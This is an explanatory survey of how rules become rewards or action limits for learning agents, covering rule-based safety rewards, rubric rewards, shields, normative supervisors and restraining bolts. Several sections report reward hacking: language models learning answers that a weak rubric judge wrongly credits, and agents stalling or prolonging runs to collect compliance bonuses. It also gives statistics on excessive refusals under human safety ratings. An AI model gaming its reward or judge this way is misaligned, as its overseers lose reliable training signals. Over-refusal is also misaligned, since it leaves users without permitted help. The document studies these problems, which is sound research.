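OpenAI did this for safety training in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the company's guidelines into propositions such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response is judgmental". A grader model answers yes or no for each, and its probability of answering yes becomes a feature φᵢ. Further features combine propositions into classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable". The total reward is

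R_total = R_model + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_model comes from an ordinary reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights wᵢ to ranked examples, requiring a better response to score at least 1 more than a worse one. If the reward model scores a judgmental refusal 0.5 higher than a polite one, for instance, the rules have to score the polite one at least 1.5 higher. The examples were synthetic, and researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

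Human evaluators then measured how often the trained models avoided unsafe content and how often they answered harmless requests. The F1 score combines the two rates.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules avoided most of the excessive refusals that came with human ratings. Their lead over training for helpfulness alone was only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The method also needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, the next largest 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%.

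Since 2025, researchers have extended this approach to rubrics, lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a pass-or-fail reward amounts to a rubric with a single criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the desirable criteria the answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all criteria.

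For example, a rubric for a medical question might give +5 for naming the likely diagnosis, +3 for explaining when to seek emergency care and −2 for recommending an unnecessary antibiotic. An answer that names the diagnosis, omits the emergency advice and does not recommend the antibiotic scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Rubrics can also improve training where a correct answer exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which rubrics penalised faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed. In another experiment it covers, combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

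### When the judge can be wrong

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a language model's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over many answers, but bias does not. If the judge favours long or confident answers, the model can get more reward by writing that way. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, however long or confident it is.

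Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models checked the judges' verdicts but did not affect the reward. Before training began, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8%, according to the panel's majority vote.

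During training, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had started crediting since the previous checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The judge's average error rate before training was a poor guide to its reliability as a reward, because training moved the model toward answers that the judge misjudged. Its typical error was to give full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely addressed the right topic.

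The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was much harder to exploit. On medical questions, the share of wrongly credited new criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end of training, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. However, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers even to those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

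*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a cheap countermeasure that leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the rubric worked best. A more accurate judge also helps, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

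## Rules that limit actions instead of changing the reward

Most of the systems described so far turn a rule into a number, so an agent like the cleaning robot will break the rule if it gains enough by doing so. A larger penalty makes violations rarer, but to choose one that always works, the designer has to know the most the agent could gain by breaking the rule.

Penalties also don't prevent violations during training, because the agent learns from the violations it commits, and changing a rule later requires retraining the agent. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. If the car's rules are part of its reward, a new rule about cyclists has no effect until the car is retrained with it.

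Researchers who use rewards concede much of this. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), which describes a new restraining bolt, acknowledges that the previous one relied on trial and error to set the penalties, needed retraining whenever a norm changed, and could not guarantee that an optimal policy would minimise violations.

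The alternative is to leave the reward alone and limit what the agent can do.

### Shielding

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shielding in 2018. It works in four steps:

1. The designer writes the rule as a temporal-logic formula, such as □¬(wet_floor ∧ fast), and a program turns it into an automaton.
2. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment, which lists every state that could follow each action. The model needs no probabilities or rewards.
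3. A program combines the two and assumes that the environment always responds in the worst possible way. It marks every state in which the rule is broken, then every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked states are safe.
4. While the agent trains or works, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to a safe state. It can give the agent a list of these actions in advance, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it.

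Suppose the cleaning robot moves one, two or three squares per step, can change its speed by only one per step, and counts as fast at any speed above one. If it is two squares from the puddle at a speed of three, it hasn't broken the rule yet. But the slowest it can go next is two, which takes it onto the wet floor too fast, so the program marks this state as unsafe. The shield therefore stops the robot from accelerating from two to three when the puddle is five squares away.

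A safe state always has at least one permitted action, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training. Both properties depend on the model. If wet wheels brake more slowly than the model assumes, the shield will allow violations. If the designer allows for every possible slip, the shield may block nearly every action, or the program may classify even the starting state as unsafe.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little learn the limits from demonstrations, so they don't need a model. In each state, the agent may choose only among the actions that demonstrators took there, and if they all took the same action, it must take that one. In a simulated supermarket, their agent learned to shop faster than ordinary learners and violated no norms. However, the method assumes that actions always succeed, and it rules out harmless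 actions that nobody demonstrated.

Shields work best for simple safety rules. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) argues that temporal logic is poorly suited to permissions and to duties that arise from a violation. It also notes that a shield is computed before the agent starts, whereas the paper's system can add new rules while the agent is running.

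### The normative supervisor

That system is the normative supervisor. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, first presented it as a filter for an already trained agent. Neufeld later used the same module as a judge that punishes the agent during training, so the two approaches can be compared with the same rules and reasoning software.

The test environment is the video game Pac-Man. The agent earns 10 points for each food pellet, 500 for eating them all and 200 for each ghost it eats, and it loses a point per step. It can eat ghosts only while they are "scared", which happens after it eats a power pellet. At other times, the ghosts eat Pac-Man. The "vegan" version adds the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

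At each step, the supervisor translates the situation into a theory in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions whose rules can override one another. A theory has four parts, ⟨F, R_O, R_C, >⟩. F contains the facts, R_O contains the rules about what the agent ought to do, R_C contains the rules about what counts as what, and > specifies which rule wins in a conflict.

Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two squares north of it, at (2, 5). The theory then includes:

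- Facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5), scared
- pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → in_north_range
- ⇒ O(¬eat)
- scared, in_north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north)

The arrow → marks a rule without exceptions, and ⇒ marks a rule that another can override. O means "it is obligatory that". The second line is needed because the ghost might move south and meet Pac-Man halfway. The supervisor passes the theory to a theorem prover, SPINdle, which accepts an obligation if some applicable rule supports it and every rule for the opposite either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one. Here it derives O(¬north), so moving north is forbidden. If a designer adds an explicit permission to eat ghosts, that permission blocks O(¬eat) and also removes the ban on moving north.

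When used as a filter, the supervisor removes all forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining one with the highest Q-value. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil: it assumes in turn that each action is taken, counts how many rules apply and how many are defeated, and keeps the actions with the largest difference between the two counts.

As a judge, the supervisor lets the agent do as it likes and returns a second reward:

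R_norm(s, a) = −1 if the theory for s proves O(¬a), and 0 otherwise

The agent learns a separate Q-function for this reward, R_norm. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies do best on R_norm, since doubling the penalty doubles every policy's total penalty. The size still matters if the agent adds the two Q-values using a fixed weight.

### Filter and judge compared

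Neufeld tested both uses, separately and together, over 1,000 games each. The small maze has 5 × 3 squares and one ghost, and the large one has 20 × 11 squares and two ghosts.

| Maze | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | none | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Small | judge | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Small | filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small | both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
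| Large | none | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Large | judge | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
| Large | filter | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Large | both | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

In the small maze, the filter eliminated violations, but the agent lost many games because its policy still relied on eating the ghost. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back at a gate because it may not cross private land, when it could have taken another route from the start. But the filter was active only in the test games. An agent trained with it would probably have found better ways to play within the limits, so the result is better evidence about adding a filter after training than about filters in general.

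In the large maze, the filter and the judge were about equally effective, since the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts in 1,000 games could easily be chance. Using both led to half as many violations as using the filter alone. The judge's results here come from using a weighted sum of the two Q-values. When the norms had strict priority instead, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate anything.

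The game is an undemanding test of the theorem prover. Neufeld and colleagues also trained a policy without telling it when ghosts are scared, so it learned to always avoid them. With no supervisor, it ate only 0.067 ghosts per game.

The filter's advantage is clearer when the rules change. It can apply any distinction in its facts, so when Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the agent with the filter needed no new training and ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. A trained agent can learn only the distinctions that its inputs preserve. The agent trained by the judge kept avoiding both ghosts because its Q-function received only the number of ghosts nearby, not their colours. After Neufeld gave it a separate input for the blue ghost, it used the permission but also ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games.

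The filter has to run for as long as the agent does. On a laptop, Neufeld and colleagues measured an average of 1.1 milliseconds for an ordinary query and 45.6 milliseconds for a search for the lesser evil. Their theories rarely had more than 50 rules, and the researchers expect problems in applications that must process a lot of data very quickly. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, reduces the delay by working out the prover's conclusions in advance and storing them as a function. That version also counts violations, which makes it possible to distinguish bad actions from worse ones.

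### What a filter cannot prevent

Almost all the remaining violations in the vegan game happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, where every option, including standing still, could end with it eating a ghost. The supervisor checks only one step ahead, so it had allowed the moves that led there.

Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a rule against touching the power pellets, since ghosts never become scared without them. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. Its policy had not learned about the ban, so it kept choosing the blocked direction. The next best action was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could remain stuck until a ghost caught it. When the ban covered the area around each power pellet, Pac-Man never won, because some of the food was in those areas.

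A filter that does not affect the reward also leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. In another version of the game, Pac-Man was free to eat ghosts once it had first violated the norm. It committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the extra points taught it to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable, and they suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation. The evidence that it learned this is thin, since the ordinary vegan agent had eaten 43 ghosts, but the extra points do give the agent an incentive to get into such situations.

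The supervisor's successor has a similar problem, in that it can stop the agent from completing its task. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that must take its passenger to a destination, or head for safety if there is a hurricane. With the filter, the taxi always headed for safety in an emergency, but the share of passengers it delivered fell from 98% to 55%. Part of this drop is intended, because safety takes priority over the journey, but the taxi also waited so long at the shelter that it sometimes ran out of time.

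The narrator can at least explain such choices. If a passenger asks why the taxi went west instead of east to the hotel, the narrator traces the decision back through the rules. A hurricane counts as an emergency, going east would oppose safety, and safety outranks duty. When a penalty is used instead, its effect is spread across thousands of Q-values, with no comparable record of why the agent chose an action.

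### Planning several steps ahead

Adam and Eiter address the filter's short horizon with a "policy fix", a change to the agent's policy that minimises the total penalty for violations in the worst case. If several changes are equally good, they choose the one closest to the agent's own ranking of actions. Computing a fix for the entire future is too slow, so their program plans only the next k steps, and the agent normally takes one step before planning again.

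The program uses answer set programming, in which a designer describes what a solution must look like and a solver finds one. One part of the program generates possible sequences of actions, and the other checks each sequence against everything the environment could do in response. If no sequence is sure to avoid violations, the solver picks one that keeps the penalty for them low. Adam and Eiter point out that the normative supervisor is essentially the special case k = 1.

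In one experiment, an agent had to cross a 100 × 100 grid without stepping on plants or on frogs, which move unpredictably. In the runs below, the program considered only the area within three squares of the agent:

| Steps planned | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy fix | 4.00 | 2.80 | – |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.28 s |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 0.30 s |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.47 s |
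| 6 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.44 s |

Extending the view to five squares while planning six steps raised the time per step to 6.5 seconds without reducing the number of deaths. In these experiments, Adam and Eiter let the program weigh violations against the agent's preferences, partly so that the agent would not get stuck when every plan involved a violation.

Planning ahead also helped in a larger Pac-Man maze with four ghosts. When planning one step ahead, the vegan agent ate 0.09 ghosts per game and won 78% of its games. When planning six steps ahead with the same view, it ate 0.03 and won 88%, more than the 81% it won with no norms. The average time per plan stayed within 54 milliseconds. In a third test, on a simulated network router, policy fixes cut violations of a rule about storing low-priority data from 2,352 to 128 in the busiest scenario. The number of requests the router could answer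 from its memory fell from 10 to 7 in that scenario, but did not fall in the other four.

Like a shield, a policy fix needs a model of the environment. Adam and Eiter's method also needs a ranking of actions in every state, which a table of Q-values provides. A fix can be computed for a new rule at short notice, but it looks only k steps ahead, so it cannot rule out an unavoidable violation at step k + 1. Adam and Eiter recommend it as an interim solution until the agent has trained with the new rule. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to teach new norms to agents that use deep neural networks.

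*Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (Schmitt, 2025) compares planning with reward shaping in a game where an agent slides across a frozen lake. Planning sped up learning but struggled with moving obstacles that its model did not describe properly. Reward shaping improved compliance but risked slowing learning or producing a worse policy. Schmitt, like Neufeld, recommends combining the two methods.

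### Judges that give reasons

A judge can also correct the rules themselves. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The agent may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the water, and people who have fallen in and will drown without help.

The agent has an explicit theory of default rules, each linking a fact to an obligation. For example, a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. The theory also ranks the rules for cases where the agent can't follow both. The theory may start out empty, in which case the agent walks past a drowning person. A judge then tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the missing rule. The agent likewise updates the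 ranking when it gets feedback on a conflict between two duties.

With only a penalty, the agent would know that it had done something wrong but would need many examples to work out whether the person, the water or the package was the problem. A stated reason identifies the relevant fact at once and applies wherever that fact holds. People can also read the resulting theory.

In Dargasz's first tests, the agent learned rules from feedback and acted on them. The feedback came from a program that applied its own rules and always supplied reasons in terms the agent could process. The tests therefore show that the agent can recover rules somebody has already written, but not how it would handle feedback from human judges who disagree or give vague reasons.

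A shield can enforce the ban on pushing people off the bridge, but it cannot make the agent rescue anyone if the agent has never learned how. Dargasz therefore proposes training a separate network for the rescue with reinforcement learning, which again requires a reward.

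## Should the reward pay for compliance or punish violations?

A designer who puts a rule into the reward can give the agent a bonus for complying or a penalty for violations. The two options can lead to very different behaviour because many rules apply only under some condition.

### Paid for doing nothing

AIhub gives the example of a rule that nearby cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, "if B then A" is false only when B is true and A is false, so a car satisfies the rule whenever the crossing is empty, no matter what it does. A car rewarded whenever it satisfies the rule therefore earns the reward at every step without pedestrians, even while parked.

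An agent can satisfy a rule without ever triggering its requirement, which researchers in formal verification call vacuous satisfaction. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a frozen lake under the rule that if it ever steps on a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, one by visiting "act" and then "reset", the other by avoiding "act". Both satisfy the rule and earn the same return. To tell them apart, Bacchiani checks whether a path would still satisfy the rule if "reset" were impossible. If so, the agent never had to do what the rule demands.

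Restraining bolts, which reward an agent for satisfying temporal-logic formulas, also reward vacuous satisfaction. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, prove that if B never becomes true during a run, the automaton for "always, if B then A" is in an accepting state at every step. The agent is therefore rewarded at every step. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

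The reason is simple arithmetic. Let v be 1 if the agent violates the rule at a given step and 0 otherwise. A payment of r for each compliant step is

r(1 − v) = r − rv

Paying r for compliance is therefore the same as punishing each violation by r and adding a bonus of r for every step of the run. Over T steps, the bonus is worth

r + γr + … + γᵀ⁻¹r = r(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

If every run has the same length, all policies get the same bonus, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. But if the agent can influence when a run ends, the bonus gives it a reason to prolong the run. With γ = 0.9 and r = 10 per step, the bonus is worth about 65 over ten steps and 79 over fifteen.

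Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert, encountered the same problem earlier. In Jena, Agrawal and Sycara's *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), a neural network rewards each step for resembling the expert's behaviour. If these rewards are never negative, the agent can follow the expert almost to the goal and then alternate forever between an expert action and some other action, much like the agent that shuttled between two states to collect a bonus. If each expert action earns R, the loop's discounted return is γR / (1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds the R for the final step when γ is above 0.618, and most designers choose a much higher γ.

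Rewards that are always negative have the opposite effect, because the agent accumulates less negative reward when a run ends sooner. In the simplest test environments, where only reaching the goal ended a run, agents learned to reach it even when the rewards contained no information about the expert. Where a run could also end in failure, for example when the agent opened the wrong door, agents with negative rewards learned worse policies. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) therefore chooses the sign to suit the task, and uses negative rewards for a landing task in which the end of a run usually means success.

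### The merchant who stalls

Neufeld and colleagues use a small example to argue that sometimes no size of reward for compliance is right. A merchant starts in a dangerous area where bandits attack. It can fight its way out or try to escape, but trying to escape always fails. On the way to the market, it passes a rock with ore and a tree. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market.

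The rule is □(at_tree → ¬extract), which forbids taking wood, and the merchant earns r for each compliant step. It has three policies to choose from. It can obey, by fighting its way out and selling only ore. It can break the rule by also taking wood. Or it can stall by trying to escape until, after 15 attempts, it has taken the maximum damage and loses 50 points. The paper gives these values:

| Policy | Points from the task | Payments for compliance |
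|---|---|---|
| Obey | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Break the rule | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall | −50γ¹⁵ | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) |

Obeying is better than breaking the rule if the lost payment outweighs the profit from the wood:

rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, so r > 50 + 100γ⁶

With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14. Obeying is better than stalling if the points from the task outweigh the five extra payments:

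50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

This requires r to be below 59.99, so no value of r meets both conditions. A different γ might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's original task.

Now suppose the merchant loses r for taking wood and gains nothing for complying. The last column becomes 0 for obeying, −rγ⁴ for breaking the rule and 0 for stalling. Obeying now beats stalling for any r, with a value of 75.37 against −10.29. It still beats breaking the rule if r is above 103.14, so any punishment above that makes obeying the best option.

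### Does the example hold up?

The table assumes that the merchant loses only one payment when it takes wood. But the formula requires that it never take wood. Once it has done so, the automaton stays in a rejecting state for the rest of the run, and the paper's own definition allows a payment only when the automaton is in an accepting state. The merchant would then lose its payments for steps 4 to 9, and the first condition would become

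r(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) > 50 + 100γ⁶

This lowers the bound from 103.14 to 22.01. Obeying is then the best of the three policies for any r between 22.01 and 59.99.

However, the merchant should also be able to stall for a while and then obey. With r = 40, the options have these values:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Obey at once | 335.9 |
| Break the rule | 280.6 |
| Stall until the end | 307.3 |
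| Try to escape 14 times, then obey | 385.3 |

If a plan is worth V, waiting one step before starting it is worth r + γV. For the obedient merchant, waiting is better whenever r is above 21.62, but deterring it from taking wood requires 22.01, so again no payment makes it both prompt and obedient. The gap is small, though, and the published values leave out the payment for the final step of a run. If that payment is included, any r between 19.77 and 24.02 makes the merchant both prompt and obedient.

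The published example therefore does not prove its point, but it would with a small change to the map. If the tree were one step before the market, a merchant that took wood would lose only one payment. Then r would have to be above 140 to deter it, but stalling until the end would already be better than obeying at a much lower r. AIhub is therefore right that no payment works in some scenarios. In others, the designer has to find a workable range, which depends on the length of the run and the value of the task.

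The original bounds also hold again if the automaton is reset after each violation. Designers often need this reset because, without it, a merchant that has taken wood once loses nothing by taking more.

### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues propose a normative restraining bolt, whose formulas describe violations instead of compliance:

NRB = ⟨L, {(ψ₁, −r₁), …, (ψₙ, −rₙ)}⟩

L is the labelling function, each ψᵢ describes a violation, and each rᵢ is a positive number, so the agent loses rᵢ when ψᵢ becomes true. The formulas can also mention the agent's actions, because norms often forbid an action whatever its result. Neufeld's earlier theorem-prover judge also punished only violations, but it did not cover deadlines. The new design covers three kinds of obligation:

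| Obligation | Violation formula | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: when B holds, A must hold | ◇(B ∧ ¬A) | driving fast on a wet floor |
| Maintenance: after B, A must hold until D | ◇(B ∧ (¬D U ¬A)) | driving onto the carpet before the wheels are dry |
| Achievement: after B, A must happen before D | ◇(B ∧ (¬A U D)) | not reaching the market by sunset |

An exception is a second formula with a positive reward that cancels the punishment. For example, the merchant might lose 100 for taking wood but gain 100 if it had none before. The two rewards cancel for the first piece of wood, and the merchant loses 100 for the second. The designer has to anticipate every exception. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) describes a later version that permits a violation whenever the values behind the norm justify it.

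Once a formula such as ◇(B ∧ ¬A) becomes true, it stays true, so the agent would be punished at every later step even if it had stopped misbehaving. To prevent this, the bolt resets the automaton after each violation. For an immediate or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation still applies. For example, if the robot drives onto the carpet with wet wheels, it must still leave the carpet.

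A follow-up by the same researchers, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), builds the reset into the decision process and computes the punishments. It also proves that if the agent can do its best on every norm at once, the resulting policy minimises the discounted number of violations. Discounting makes later violations count for less, so even this agent has some reason to postpone a violation it cannot avoid.

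### Obligation as liability to punishment

The design follows an account of obligation that the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed in the 1950s. As Smiley (1964) summarises it in *Relative necessity*, an action is obligatory if omitting it entails a sanction. Anderson wanted to define obligation using only the ordinary logic of necessity and possibility, so he defined "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if not p, then s", where s stands for the sanction or liability to it. He added the axiom that s is not itself necessary, since otherwise everything would be obligatory.

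The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes a definition by Stig Kanger, in which p is obligatory if, necessarily, p holds whenever all normative demands are met. This is logically equivalent to the definition based on violations, because "all demands are met" is the negation of "some demand has been violated". The two definitions produce different incentives when used as rewards, because an agent that earns a reward whenever all demands are met is also rewarded for prolonging the run.

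Philosophers can doubt that liability to punishment makes an action obligatory, a question also raised in the encyclopedia. A designer can use the restraining bolt without answering it.

### The 2024 case studies

Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative bolt on a larger merchant map. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought whenever bandits attacked. They then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms:

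| Set of norms | Rewards | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacifist": stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up your goods | −5 for entering; −120 for not giving up the goods | It gave up its goods in a dangerous area it could not avoid, then bypassed a second one |
| "Environmentally friendly": do not take wood, unless you have none | −100 for taking wood; +100 for the exception | It took wood exactly once |
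| "Early": after leaving home, reach the market before sunset | −50 for being late | It took a shorter, less profitable route |

The pacifist norms include a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once the merchant has violated another norm. The merchant must give up its goods only when it is in an area it should not have entered. If a designer combined both norms into a single formula, entering the area would make the whole formula false, and the merchant would have no further incentive to give up its goods. Punishing each violation separately preserves that incentive. Without the reset, the merchant would also have had no incentive to avoid the second dangerous area.

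These case studies show that the bolt can express such norms and that an agent can learn them. They provide little evidence of reliability, since each shows a single route on one map. Neufeld and colleagues also give no figures comparing the normative bolt with the original one.

Later results in Pac-Man are stronger. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks with PPO and with DQN, a version of Q-learning. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. When punished for eating ghosts, they ate fewer than 0.01. Punishment did not make them passive, since they won 93% of games instead of 84% with DQN, and 89% instead of 85% with PPO. Their average scores fell by 621 and 660 points, less than the value of the ghosts they no longer ate.

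### When punishment leads to inaction

Punishment can make an agent passive in other tasks. If waiting breaks no rule and brings no negative reward, the agent does better to wait whenever the expected punishments for acting outweigh the rewards of the task. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must avoid collisions above all else and stays in the garage because every trip carries some risk.

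An agent may also learn to wait when acting would be better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, trained DQN agents in a simulated café with an unstated rule, such as a ban on entering a marked zone. The agents could see when someone was sanctioned for breaking it. Each agent had two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It earned 10 for each goal and lost 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation. Li and colleagues tried 50 rules and two network designs, with and without the penalties for collisions and violations:

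| Network | Penalties | Task success | Both goals reached without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | no | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Simple | yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | no | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

With penalties, the agents spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they did nothing else. Reaching both goals without a violation or collision would have earned more reward than waiting, so the penalties probably kept the agents from discovering how to do it. Li and colleagues removed both penalties at once, so the experiment does not show which one was responsible.

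A reward for each compliant step would probably have made matters worse, since an agent that waits usually complies. Li and colleagues instead rewarded each move towards the goal. Task success rose to 39.0% with the simple network and 54.7% with the convolutional one, but compliance did not consistently improve. The agent reached both goals without a violation in 8.7% and 7.3% of runs, respectively.

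Another option is to punish inaction by adding an obligation with a deadline. This works for the "early" merchant because the sun sets whether or not the merchant moves. It works less well if the agent controls the deadline. In one Pac-Man experiment, Neufeld and colleagues required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, but also punished it for eating ghosts. The DQN agent won only 18% of its games. In about half of its games it violated neither norm, which means its score never reached 100, either because it held back or because a ghost caught it early. The PPO agent won 82% of its games under the same norms.

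### Limiting the payment

A designer who prefers positive rewards can give them only when the rule applies and the agent obeys it. In the original example, the merchant would receive r for passing the tree without taking wood and nothing for stalling. Any r above 103.14 would then work, just as with punishment. But this reward also gives the agent a reason to seek out situations where the rule applies. A cleaning robot rewarded for driving slowly on wet floors may look for wet floors or spill water itself.

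Jena and colleagues reward actions that resemble the expert's and penalize the rest. An agent that alternates between the two kinds of action then loses on one step what it gains on another, and they show that in their simplified model finishing the task is always better.

The payment can also come once, at the end of a run without violations. In the merchant example, any r above 194.08 then works, because stalling only delays the payment, which makes it worth less. However, once the merchant has taken wood, it can no longer earn the payment, so it has no reason to leave the next tree alone.

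## How should conflicting verdicts be combined?

Most learning algorithms need a single reward number, so a system with several rules has to combine their verdicts into one. Researchers call this step scalarisation. If some action satisfies every rule, most ways of combining the verdicts will favour it. When the rules conflict, the agent has to break at least one, and the method of combination largely determines which.

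### Average, minimum and random choice

AJAR, the system whose judges weigh arguments, can combine its judges' scores in three ways. Suppose three judges give an action 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.1. The third method draws one of the scores at random and uses it as the reward. The probability of drawing judge j's score fⱼ is

(1 − fⱼ) / Σ(1 − fₖ)

where the sum runs over all judges, so low scores are more likely. Here the probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. The agent's Q-values reflect the expected reward, which is about 0.28.

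| Scores | Average | Minimum | Random choice (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging the verdicts lets a high score make up for a low one, so an agent can neglect one moral value if the others are easier to satisfy. Using the minimum score prevents this, because the agent has to improve on its lowest-scoring value until another one becomes the lowest. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* derives the minimum from a principle in Aristotelian ethics, which recommends the action whose worst consequence is the least immoral.

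But the minimum can fail to reward improvement. Suppose a designer's mistake in one argument graph prevents its judge from ever scoring above 0.2. The reward then can't exceed 0.2 either. As long as the other judges' scores are above that, raising one of them from 0.3 to 0.9 doesn't change the reward. A sound rule that the agent has no way to satisfy would have the same effect.

Chaput introduced the random choice to solve this problem, since the agent then occasionally receives one of the other scores. However, the formula can lower the expected reward when a score rises. In the table, raising the third score from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers the expected reward from 0.28 to 0.23, because the agent then never receives the third score. If one of three judges always gives 0.2, the expected reward is highest when the other two each give about 0.71. If both gave 1, the agent would receive 0.2 every time.

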